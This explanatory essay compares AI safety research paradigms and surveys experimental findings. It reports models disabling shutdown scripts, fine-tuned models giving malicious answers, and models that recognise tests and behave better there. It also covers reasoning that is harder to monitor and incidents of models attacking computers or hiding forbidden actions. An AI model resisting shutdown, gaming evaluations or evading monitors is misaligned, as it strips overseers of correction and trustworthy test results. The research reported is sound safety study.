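# Competing research paradigms in AI safety: experiment and theory, technical work and governance, near-term and long-term

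## What does AI safety cover, and what is a research paradigm?

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. In the 2000s, a handful of writers and small institutes worked on it. Company teams, university groups and government bodies now do so too. People in the field disagree about whether to run experiments on existing systems or reason about AI systems in general, and about whether to prevent harm through the design of the technology or through the rules and institutions around it. They also differ on timescale, with some researchers working on harms that are already happening and others on dangers from systems more capable than today's. People sometimes call these camps rival "paradigms", a term they take from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used it in a stricter sense than most people who use it now.

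Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to handle loan applications. The agent is built around a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on vast quantities of it. The bank has connected the model to customer records and email. The agent reads each applicant's documents, looks up missing facts, writes to the applicant and recommends a decision.

An experimenter would build a copy of this arrangement with invented applicants. If the bank scores the agent on how many files it closes in a day, the experimenter could leave it a way to close files without reading them, count how often it does so, and vary the instructions to see which ones change the rate. She might also examine the model's internal computation while this happens, which researchers call interpretability. A theorist would ask how any sufficiently capable agent will behave if its score only roughly matches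 what its owner wants, and would look for the answer in definitions and proofs. A policy researcher would ask who decided that the agent was fit for use, who pays when it wrongly refuses a loan, and whether a regulator could ever find out. A fairness auditor would send in pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name or neighbourhood, and compare the refusals.

The experimenter and the theorist disagree about method. The policy researcher may accept all their findings and still think that the bank's incentives matter more than the model's design. The auditor and the theorist differ on timescale. Any harm the auditor finds is already affecting loan applicants, while the theorist cares mostly about future agents that could do far worse than refuse a loan. These concerns are usually labelled "near-term" and "long-term", though Prunkl and Whittlestone, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*,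 point out that researchers use the terms ambiguously and inconsistently. The four people don't fit neatly into separate camps, because the auditor is also running an experiment and needs somebody with authority over the bank to act on the result.

### Four fields and two meanings of "safety"

The experimenter and the theorist both work on alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. An agent that closes files unread is misaligned in a small way, because it does what the bank measured instead of what the bank wanted. The policy researcher works on AI governance, which covers the laws, standards, institutions and company rules that shape how people build and use AI, as well as research on them. The auditor works in AI ethics, the research tradition that studies fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of systems in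 use.

"AI safety" has a broad and a narrow sense, and its relation to AI ethics depends on which is meant. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) uses the narrow sense. Häggström, a mathematician who places his own contributions mostly on the safety side, assigns the problems of present-day systems, such as bias, deepfakes, privacy and energy use, to AI ethics. In his usage, AI safety deals mainly with what happens once AI can rival humanity for control, and so with existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. He adds that the difference is mostly one of emphasis and that the boundaries are loose.

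In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broad use. Under their Safety Conception, a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems, so the fairness auditor is a safety researcher. They call the narrow use the Catastrophic Conception and find it throughout the field's descriptions of itself, sometimes alongside the broad one. Wikipedia's entry, for instance, defines AI safety as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then describes the field as particularly concerned with existential risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that many researchers would accept the broad definition if asked but apply the narrow one in practice. The papers, websites and mission statements they quote show that the narrow use is common, but not what share of the field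 follows it.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the choice of definition matters because the boundaries of a discipline affect who counts as an expert, which projects win funding and whom governments consult. If officials ask for advice on "AI safety" and the term excludes the auditor, they may not hear her findings, however much harm those findings would prevent. But someone who thinks extinction far outweighs every other harm has a reason to want a term for work on it. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a blog post by a founding research director of the British government's AI institute, records that some researchers adopted "AI existential safety" precisely to fight the dilution of "AI safety". Harding and Kirk-Giannini want every project judged on its merits, but the broad definition doesn't settle the harder question of how to weigh a measured bias in lending against an unmeasured chance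 of catastrophe, which is what the two sides disagree about in the first place.

Even the broad definition has limits. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude most work on authority, such as whether a bank may legitimately hand such decisions to a machine at all, and on justice, such as what the bank owes to people it has already wronged, because the aim of that work isn't to reduce harm. They also reject defining the field by its method. Some authors treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in a designed system, estimates how likely they are and reduces them. That definition would exclude the theorist's work, as well as proposals such as licensing AI models based on how much computation went into training them.

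*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) distinguishes a concept from the conceptions people form of it. Nearly everyone accepts the concept of justice, for example, but people hold different conceptions of what it requires. Similarly, a critic can accept the concept of AI safety while rejecting one conception of it, such as one that gives human-level AI a special place in history. The broad concept is better for comparing the field's divisions, because the narrower definitions presuppose answers to the disputes over timescale and method.

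### Where the divisions came from

The oldest of these strands is an argument about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. Steve Omohundro, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others developed it in the 2000s, and Nick Bostrom wrote a book on it, *Superintelligence* (2014). Häggström outlines the argument as two claims. The first is that people can build, before very long, a machine vastly better than humans at the skills needed to take control of the world. The second is that such a machine may pursue goals at odds with human welfare unless its makers take great care. Two theses support the second claim. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so an intelligent machine need not be benevolent. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that almost any final goal gives a sufficiently intelligent agent reason to keep itself running,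 acquire resources and protect its goal from change. Nobody could test this on a superintelligent machine, and the work was largely philosophical. Much of it came from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) connected AI safety to mainstream machine learning. The paper, by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, is about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real AI systems. It sets out five problems, using an office-cleaning robot as the running example.

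- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quicker way across the room, and nobody told it that vases matter.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object.
- **Safe exploration.** It may try out new ways of mopping, but it should never try a wet mop in an electrical socket.
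- **Distributional shift.** It learned its habits in a factory, and the harsh cleaning fluids that worked there do damage in an office.

Amodei and colleagues sort these by what went wrong. With side effects and reward hacking, the designer wrote down the wrong objective. With oversight, the designer can recognise the right behaviour, but it is impractical to check for it often. In the last two cases, the objective may be correct, but the system goes wrong because it learns from poor or unrepresentative data.

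The treatment of side effects illustrates the paper's approach. An obvious remedy is to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings, by an amount *d*(*s*ᵢ, *s*₀) that measures the distance between the room's present state, *s*ᵢ, and its initial state, *s*₀. But that gives the robot a reason to prevent every change, including those made by other people. A better version compares the future under the robot's actual behaviour with the future under a passive policy, π_null, in which the robot stands still, so that only the robot's own effects count. Yet standing still isn't always harmless (the robot may be carrying a heavy box), and the result depends on how the programmer describes the room. A spinning fan, for example, is unchanging on one description and always changing on another. These proposals don't solve the problem, but they turn a general worry, that a machine will be indifferent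 to whatever its makers forgot to mention, into a quantity that researchers can test in simulation.

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues wrote that talk of extreme scenarios could lead to needlessly speculative discussion. They contrasted their own "empirical study of practical safety problems" with the more philosophical work of what they called the futurist community. They also listed fairness, privacy, security, misuse, transparency and policy as related problems that they supported but would not treat. Their choices already show the outlines of today's divisions. They chose experiment over philosophy and technical problems over policy, but they declined to choose a timescale, saying that their approach would probably help with risks "both short- and long-term".

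*“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* gives a less flattering account of the same moment. In it, the former research director says that people adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015 to make work on existential risk respectable, because the term also covered such things as self-driving cars that don't crash. This is one insider's reading of other people's motives, but it fits Harding and Kirk-Giannini's observation that the catastrophic sense is as old as the phrase itself, if the people who chose the broad term were worried specifically about existential risk.

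Research on fairness and accountability developed separately, around documented failures of systems already in use. Its topics include algorithmic bias, the subject of an influential 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, as well as misinformation, privacy and the concentration of power in private hands. Häggström recalls that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who took leave to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022, had believed until shortly before then that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms. Aaronson then discovered that the two communities "despise each other", which Häggström thinks is overstated but has some truth in it.

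Governments became involved in AI safety in 2023. That spring, two widely publicised open letters warned of existential risk from AI. In November, Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and launched an AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced its own institute the same week. The American institute described its purpose as advancing "the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI", wording that both sides of the dispute over definitions could accept. In 2025, both governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names.

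### Kuhn's paradigms

Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, defined paradigms as "universally recognized scientific achievements" that, for a time, show researchers in a field what good problems and solutions look like. A paradigm in this sense begins with work successful enough to draw researchers away from competing approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do, so it is more than an outlook or a preference for certain methods. Students learn the field by working through its solved problems, which Kuhn called exemplars, and then approach new problems in the same way. He compared a paradigm to a judge's decision in common law, which later courts extend to new cases.

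His most detailed example is electricity. In the first half of the eighteenth century there were almost as many views of its nature as important experimenters. One group took attraction, and the charge produced by rubbing, as the basic facts. They explained repulsion away as a kind of mechanical rebound and put off the study of conduction. Another group thought attraction and repulsion were equally basic, but had just as much trouble with conduction. A third treated electricity as a fluid that runs through certain materials, which accounted for conduction, but struggled to explain attraction and repulsion. These experimenters were competent, read each other's work and made real discoveries, but they had no shared foundation. Each writer had to build the subject up from the beginning, and their books argued with rival schools as much as they described nature.

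Researchers who thought electricity was a fluid had reason to try bottling it, and in the 1740s at least two who tried independently invented the Leyden jar, a device that stores charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did more than anything else to turn his fluid theory into a paradigm, even though the theory never fully explained why two negatively charged bodies repel each other. Within a few decades, electrical researchers had stopped arguing about fundamentals and were building specialised instruments and writing short articles for one another.

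Kuhn called the earlier stage the pre-paradigm period, and researchers dispute whether AI safety is still in it. Kuhn admitted that his contrast between this period and the later one was too schematic, since each early school has something much like a paradigm. He also noted that a field usually gains specialist journals and societies with its first paradigm, but he exempted medicine, technology and law because they exist mainly to meet an outside social need.

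Once a community has a paradigm, it does what Kuhn called normal science. It measures the important quantities more exactly, tests the theory's predictions and extends the theory to new cases. Newton's theory of gravitation implied a universal constant of attraction, but nobody built an apparatus able to determine it until a century after his book appeared. Normal science also turns up anomalies, results that the paradigm gave no reason to expect. Most don't threaten the paradigm, and scientists solve them later or set them aside. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change* explains that only a few are severe and persistent enough to cause a crisis, in which researchers begin to question the foundations, and that even then they keep the old paradigm until they have another to replace it.

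A change of paradigm is hard to settle by argument because the two paradigms are partly incommensurable, meaning that their supporters disagree about which problems matter and what counts as a solution, use the same words for different concepts, and in some sense see different things when they look at the same experiment. The old theory that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston could explain how one obtains a combustible gas from carbon, while Lavoisier's oxygen theory could not, even after it had replaced the old one. Critics have read Kuhn as saying that such changes are irrational, and his description of them as a "conversion experience" encouraged this reading. But he held that arguments do persuade scientists, especially arguments about solved problems, precision and unexpected predictions. He claimed that no single argument compels everyone, because the choice depends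 more on a theory's promise than on its record.

Readers reasonably complained that Kuhn used "paradigm" to mean too many things. He later proposed "disciplinary matrix" for all that a community shares, namely its basic laws, its beliefs about what exists, its standards for good research and its exemplars.

### Lakatos and Laudan

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher who worked in London, thought that Kuhn had reduced scientific change to "mob psychology" and wanted a standard by which to judge it. He applied his standard to research programmes, each a series of theories with a common hard core that its supporters agree to protect. Around the core is a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, which supporters revise when a prediction fails. If a planet strays from its expected path, for example, a Newtonian looks for an unseen body and leaves the law of gravitation alone. Lakatos judged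 a programme by how its belt changes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016), a programme is progressive if each new theory in the series predicts facts that nobody expected and some of those predictions come true, as when Halley's comet returned at the time and place that Edmond Halley had calculated from Newton's laws. It is degenerating if it predicts nothing new, or if its new predictions keep failing and its supporters explain the failures away, which was Lakatos's complaint against Marxism. The verdict is never final, because a degenerating programme can recover. The standard is also hard to apply because, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it seems to require some measure of how much information a theory gives about the world, which Lakatos did not supply.

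The American philosopher Larry Laudan proposed a concept that is looser still, the research tradition. It is a set of general assumptions about what a domain contains and how to study it, and its success depends on how well it solves problems. Some of those problems are conceptual, such as an inconsistency or an unclear idea, so a tradition can make progress without new experimental support. None of its assumptions is permanently protected from revision. Eighteenth-century Newtonians treated absolute space and time as beyond question and their successors a century later did not, but Laudan counted both as members of one tradition. He also expected rival traditions to last. *Scientific Change* (1986), by Laudan and colleagues, compares the main theories of scientific change. For Kuhn, competition between sets of basic assumptions is the exception, while for Lakatos and Laudan it is the rule,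 and scientists often work with competing sets at the same time. But if every assumption can change, it becomes arbitrary whether a reformed tradition is still the old one or a new one under the same name. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the answer may have to come from the social and historical setting in which the scientists work.

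## What can experiments on existing models show?

The case for experiment rests on two claims. First, testing ideas on real systems lets researchers correct mistakes that could otherwise survive for years. Second, the advanced AI systems people worry about may resemble the models researchers can already test, so today's findings would still apply to them.

An investigation of models that resist shutdown illustrates the first claim. A model works through a series of maths problems on a computer, with a warning in its instructions that the computer will shut it down before it finishes. Some models disable the shutdown script, sometimes even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda's team describes reading the written reasoning of the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro and concluding that the model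 was confused, although anyone who knows the instrumental convergence thesis would probably see self-preservation in its behaviour. The model couldn't both finish the problems and accept the shutdown, and it sometimes put the problems first. When the researchers told it that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied. Another group, Palisade, later found that some Codex models, which specialise in coding, still occasionally resist under the same instruction, so confusion explains Gemini's behaviour but perhaps not that of every model.

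### From prosaic alignment to current practice

The second claim goes back to 2016, when Paul Christiano, a co-author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, argued that "prosaic" AI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. He meant AI that can do what people do, built by scaling up known techniques without any new insight into how intelligence works. He put the chance of such AI being built at more than 10%. If a different technology arrived instead, he expected it to reuse many of the same techniques and so share many of the same problems.

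He also thought that uncertainty about the details was a weak reason to wait. If the solution depends entirely on which of several designs is adopted, and the most likely design has a one in four chance, then someone who bets on it now has a one in four chance of doing useful work. Knowing the answer in advance would therefore speed up the work at most fourfold.

But Christiano also thought that nobody yet had an alignment method definite enough to turn into code, and that researchers would need some good ideas before they knew which experiments to run. He thought having the advanced system to work with might make them several times more efficient, but they would still need to come up with the ideas.

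Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought that nobody could align a prosaic system without a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution. If this one has none, people need to know early, because they would have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe. MIRI kept both possibilities open. A talk from the same year, MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, called it plausible that future general AI would share many qualities with existing machine learning systems. Taylor et al. (2016) set out eight research areas for aligning such systems and added that a solution must also work on much more capable systems, so it shouldn't depend on the system's ignorance of some fact it could discover.

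Large laboratories now base much of their alignment work on existing models. Anthropic's *Alignment* describes a team that develops training methods, tests whether models stay honest and harmless in a wide range of circumstances, and works on the safety structures around the models. In October 2026, Anthropic published examples of unintended actions by its model Claude that staff had observed during evaluations and internal use.

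Nanda's team explains the reasoning behind this kind of work more fully. Since nobody can study future systems directly, the team picks a goal that would matter for those systems, such as stopping models from behaving differently when tested. It then looks for a "proxy task", a problem on a current model that gives objective feedback. A proxy is good if success on it would make a researcher more confident of progress towards the larger goal. The team warns that people can optimise too hard for a proxy. For example, a lie detector that recognised only explicit admissions could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

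### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported emergent misalignment, now one of the most closely studied experimental results in the field. They fine-tuned finished models, which means they trained them further on a small set of examples. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) reused the data and describe it in detail in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. It contains 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with code that has a security flaw, such as a file that too many users can open. No comment or other text mentions the flaw, so no example states a harmful intention. A control set pairs the same requests with secure code. If only the models trained on flawed code misbehave, the flaws must be the cause, not fine-tuning or code in general.

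Betley and colleagues then asked the models eight open-ended questions, none of them about code. A second language model scored each answer for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. After training on insecure code, OpenAI's GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the newer GPT-4.1 about 50%. These answers ranged from misogyny to an intent to destroy humanity.

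The effect was much weaker in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model whose weights anyone can download. It appeared in 4.7% of coherent answers. Few researchers in this field repeat each other's experiments, but Drake and Eberstadt repeated this one and found a rate of 6.6% in a sample of 400, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.3% to 10.1%. They also scored 100 answers by hand, and their judgments of misalignment matched the automated ones every time.

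In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed that the effect isn't specific to code. Working at OpenAI, they generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics, and fine-tuned GPT-4o on correct, subtly wrong or obviously wrong answers. Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly.

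Wang and colleagues ran the same fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the effect can't be only safety training wearing off. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for each answer and has no example to copy. This makes it harder to argue that the models had absorbed malice hidden in the wording of the training examples. When they took a model fine-tuned on insecure code and trained it further on 200 good examples, the misalignment was completely suppressed.

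#### Competing explanations

Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to personas. A model trained on vast amounts of text can imitate many kinds of character, and training it on bad answers may strengthen the unpleasant ones. To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, in the hope that each corresponds to a recognisable concept. They selected the 1,000 components, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had grown most after fine-tuning, and then raised or lowered each one, which researchers call steering. Ten of them strongly controlled misalignment. Raising the most powerful, which the team named the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and lowering it suppressed misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the behaviour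 changed with it.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, obtained similar results in four open models. By steering single components, they raised misalignment in well-behaved models to as high as 62%. They then searched a million web documents for text that activates those components and found stories about villains, domination and harmful machines or people, so a model may have learned villainous characters from human writing. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content rewritten as pairs of instructions and responses did.

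The persona account also doesn't explain why a model would change its whole character when it could just learn to write bad code. One answer is that training adjusts a model to reduce its error on the examples, and a shift towards a malicious character may do this more easily than a rule that applies only to code. Drake and Eberstadt tested a version of this idea by varying how much of the model the training could alter. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which takes less compute, keeps the original weight matrix *W* fixed and adds a correction *BA*, where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices. The rank *r*, the number of columns in *B*, limits how complicated the correction can be.

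When the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-32B was fine-tuned on insecure code, 3.4% of all its answers were misaligned with LoRA, against 0.3% with full fine-tuning on the same data. Drake and Eberstadt's internal measurements fit this difference. They defined a persona direction, *P*, as the model's average internal activity when it gives misaligned answers minus its average when it gives aligned ones. The cosine between *P* and Δ, the change in activity caused by fine-tuning, was +0.17 for LoRA at rank 1 and −0.10 for full fine-tuning, so LoRA moved the model towards the persona and full fine-tuning moved it slightly away. They interpret this to mean that a model with enough freedom to learn the narrow task does not need the shortcut of adopting the persona.

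Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, however, did produce broad misalignment, in about 24% of answers. When Drake and Eberstadt steered that model away from the persona during training, the rate rose to about 50%. This result weakens the case for preventing misalignment by blocking one direction inside the model. They conclude that blocking the direction works when the persona is a shortcut to a task whose harm is hidden, as with insecure code, but backfires when the persona is only one part of a solution distributed across the model, as with the medical advice. Using their account, they correctly ranked four kinds of harmful training data by severity. That is encouraging, but a random ranking would be correct one time in 24, and all the models came from one family.

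Other researchers suspect that damage to the model is part of the cause. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning can reduce the range of characters a model can play and blur the differences between them, as well as favouring the darker ones. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark of eight open models, found that all of them became less coherent after harmful fine-tuning. It cautions that a weaker model can score worse for alignment without any change in its disposition, so some of what researchers have counted as misalignment may be lost capability.

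#### Why theory had not predicted it

Wang and colleagues suggest that Betley's result surprised researchers because people describe the training task as "producing insecure code" and its effect as "being generally evil", and nothing in ordinary usage connects the two concepts. The older theories of orthogonality and instrumental convergence concern what an agent will do once it has a goal, not which goals or habits a particular set of examples will produce. *Concrete Problems* comes closer with its discussion of distributional shift, which warns that a system may fail in situations unlike its training. But a model that failed in this way could just as well have written bad code everywhere or talked nonsense. To predict malice, a theorist would have needed to know that language models contain something like a repertoire of characters, which people learned mostly by studying the models.

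Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the misalignment is broad but much stronger on some questions than others. The original model's internal activity on a question, before any harmful training, helped predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer it.

The experiment proves that narrow training can have broad and harmful effects, but there is less evidence about how often this happens in commercial training. When Wang and colleagues trained models on data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the resulting model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. When they used real coding tasks on which models had learned to cheat, they found no broad misalignment, though deception and sabotage of oversight increased.

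### What a clean test record proves

An experiment that finds a failure settles that the failure can happen. An experiment that finds none settles much less, and a short calculation shows how much less. Suppose the bank from the previous section tries its loan agent on *n* invented applications and sees no serious failure. Let *p* be the unknown chance of a serious failure on any one application. If the tests are independent, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give a clean record only 5% of the time:

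(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

With 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000. That may satisfy the bank if it handles a few thousand applications a year and can correct its mistakes. But if customers use the same model a billion times, the bound allows 300,000 failures, and the tests can't show whether the true number is 300,000 or zero. Lowering the bound to one in a billion would take three billion clean tests. Sampling therefore works well for frequent failures but badly for rare, catastrophic ones, which is one reason researchers pursue worst-case theory. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, hopes to estimate the chance of catastrophe from a model's learned algorithm, without having to observe one.

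The calculation also favors the tester, because it assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Drake and Eberstadt collected 800 answers for each version of their model, but to only eight questions. If all 800 had been harmless, the bound of 3/800, or about 0.4%, would have applied only to those eight questions.

#### Test awareness

The bound fails if a model can recognise a test and behaves differently in it. The failure rate in tests then differs from the rate the public experiences, and running more tests will not close the gap. Unlike emergent misalignment, this problem was described in theory before it was observed. Google DeepMind's team notes that researchers had theorised about it for many years but, apart from minor cases, had not observed it before 2025.

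The team's main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% on the company's existing alignment tests. Anthropic's researchers found that the model had become much better at recognising tests. They identified a direction in its internal activity associated with that recognition and subtracted it while the model ran, and the rate rose to about 8%. Ten thousand clean results on the original tests would have given an upper bound of 0.03% on the rate of misaligned behaviour, less than a two-hundredth of the rate after the subtraction.

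The 8% comes from tests that put the model in contrived situations, so it doesn't estimate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. If the subtracted direction also included some concepts related to misalignment, removing it could itself have caused the bad behaviour. Nanda's team doesn't believe this happened but considers it an important possibility to check.

A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it in its answers or written reasoning, so researchers who read only those would miss it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues found such cases in a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, before its release (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). They used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences, and confirmed their findings by independent methods.

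Newer models make that kind of reading less reliable. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Taylor et al. warned about this situation in 2016. An ordinary behavioural test depends on the model not knowing that it is being tested, which it could discover. Experimenters have responded with better experiments that have so far found some of what the tests had missed, but each fix needs its own evidence that it worked.

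### Do results carry over to stronger systems?

Even a perfect test of today's models would not show how far its results apply to later models. Jacob Steinhardt, another co-author of *Concrete Problems*, discussed this problem in *More Is Different for AI*, a 2022 series of blog posts. The title comes from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, who argued that a large enough change in quantity can produce a change in kind. *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (Steinhardt, 2022), which makes the first argument of the series, applies this idea to machine learning, where larger systems have repeatedly shown abilities that nobody designed into them.

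The history of neural networks fits this view. Simpler methods usually beat deep networks when data and computing power are scarce, but deep networks do far better with enough of both. A researcher in 1990 could not have trained the networks that later transformed the field, and experiments on small ones would have been misleading. In machine translation, engineers moved from hand-built systems based on phrases to networks trained for translation, and then to general language models with a little extra training, and each step changed which problems were worth working on.

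In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor*, Steinhardt (2022) says that most discussions of how AI might fail use either existing systems or humans as their reference point, or "anchor". He proposes adding a third anchor, imagined cases such as an ideal agent that pursues a goal without limit. He thinks each anchor has its own weaknesses and that three are much better than two, so he doesn't conclude that researchers should give up on existing systems.

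Emergent misalignment shows how hard it is to extrapolate even to the next model. The rate rose from about 20% in GPT-4o to about 50% in its successor. This is weak evidence that susceptibility will keep rising with capability, because it comes from only two OpenAI models, whose training differed in ways outsiders can't see. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found no clear relation between susceptibility and size in its eight models. In one of them, which has an unusual architecture, the misalignment rate barely changed, from 13.5% to 13.7%, possibly because LoRA has less effect on that design.

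A more radical objection is that safety results may stop applying when the technology changes. In the 1890s, New York had more than a hundred thousand working horses, and their manure threatened public health. A sensible planner would have worked on removing it, but cars then made the problem irrelevant and created others, such as exhaust fumes, that experts on horses could not have foreseen. Cars also ran people over, as horses had, but airbags and traffic lights did not come from the methods people used to control runaway horses. Much current AI safety work similarly assumes that developers finish training a system before releasing it, that the system learns by small adjustments to its weights, and that it has a definite objective. If any of these assumptions fails, researchers may have solved the wrong problem, or their solution to the right one may no longer work.

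Christiano replied that a new technology will probably borrow from the old one, and that working on something concrete is one of the best ways to learn even if the design later changes. He added that alignment work matters most if powerful AI arrives soon, which is also when it is most likely to resemble existing systems. Google DeepMind's team similarly argues that if dangerous systems arrive within a few years, they will probably look roughly like current language models, and that people who regularly study the latest systems can adapt when those systems change. The team accepts that someone who expects a very different technology should be less enthusiastic about its work, but points out that the same goes for almost all empirical safety research. Such a person might study topics that have stayed relevant across several designs, though it is hard to know in advance which those are.

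Christiano's main point has held up since 2016. Developers got from the systems of that time to today's mostly by scaling up neural networks and refining how they train them. He was less accurate about the details. He expected developers to rely mainly on reinforcement learning, and he illustrated the danger with an automated company that maximises profit. Today's models learned first from human text, and the personas central to emergent misalignment seem to come from that text. So an alignment researcher in 2016 would have had trouble choosing the right experiments, even though the technology was continuous in the way Christiano hoped. The record supports a modest version of the empirical case, in which researchers test each new generation of models rather than assume that the last generation's results still hold.

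### From complete explanation to practical tools

Interpretability once seemed to offer a way around some of these limits. If researchers could describe every mechanism in a network, they wouldn't need to wait for a rare failure to appear in a sample, or wonder whether the model was behaving well only for the test. For years, this was the main goal of the leading teams. Two of the best-known teams have since given it less priority, largely because of experimental results.

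Nanda's team announced its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had measured progress by how accurately their components could reconstruct the model's original activity. The accuracy improved, but nobody could say how much was enough. The researchers learned more when they turned to practical tasks. They had predicted, for instance, that a classifier built from a few interpretable components would work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly proved false. In the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best tool for suppressing test awareness was a single direction derived from one pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. The team still values them for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

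*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to demand practical tests. In 2009, neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Because of a statistical error, the standard analysis of the time found brain activity that appeared to track the people's emotions. Several common interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can likewise produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends treating every explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against specific alternatives. An explanation that lets a researcher predict or change a model's behaviour, as steering did for emergent misalignment, has at least passed a test that most false explanations would fail.

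One critic of the new approach replied to Nanda's team that open-ended curiosity drives the most important discoveries, and that Newton and Darwin could not have explained in advance how their theories would be useful, let alone within ten years. The team concedes that this may be right and wants some researchers to keep working that way. But it thinks the next researcher to join would do more good on practical problems, because curiosity already attracts plenty of people to basic science. The available estimates roughly fit this view. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on the more ambitious programme, which it lists under *Reverse engineering*.

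Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team had historically worked mainly towards a long-term goal of understanding neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it had moved towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Two of the reasons he gives come directly from the behaviour of recent models. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, people need ways to monitor their internal activity. Investigators also need to establish why Claude and other systems attacked real computers or tried to hide forbidden actions in several incidents.

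The translation tool of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is typical of this newer work. One language model turns a piece of internal activity into a description, a second tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone, and training rewards both when the reconstruction is accurate. Because this training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable, the researchers judged the tool by its results. AI agents equipped with it did better than agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, sometimes without access to the data that had caused the misalignment. Lindsey's team uses tools of this kind to monitor deployed models but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The team also continues basic research on how models reason and generalise.

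## What can theory show that experiments cannot?

An experimenter who catches a model cheating can change its training and try again. She can't do that if nobody recovers from the first serious failure, or if it appears only in systems too capable to test safely. Researchers would then need good reasons to trust a system before they built it, and they might not find those reasons by observing earlier systems.

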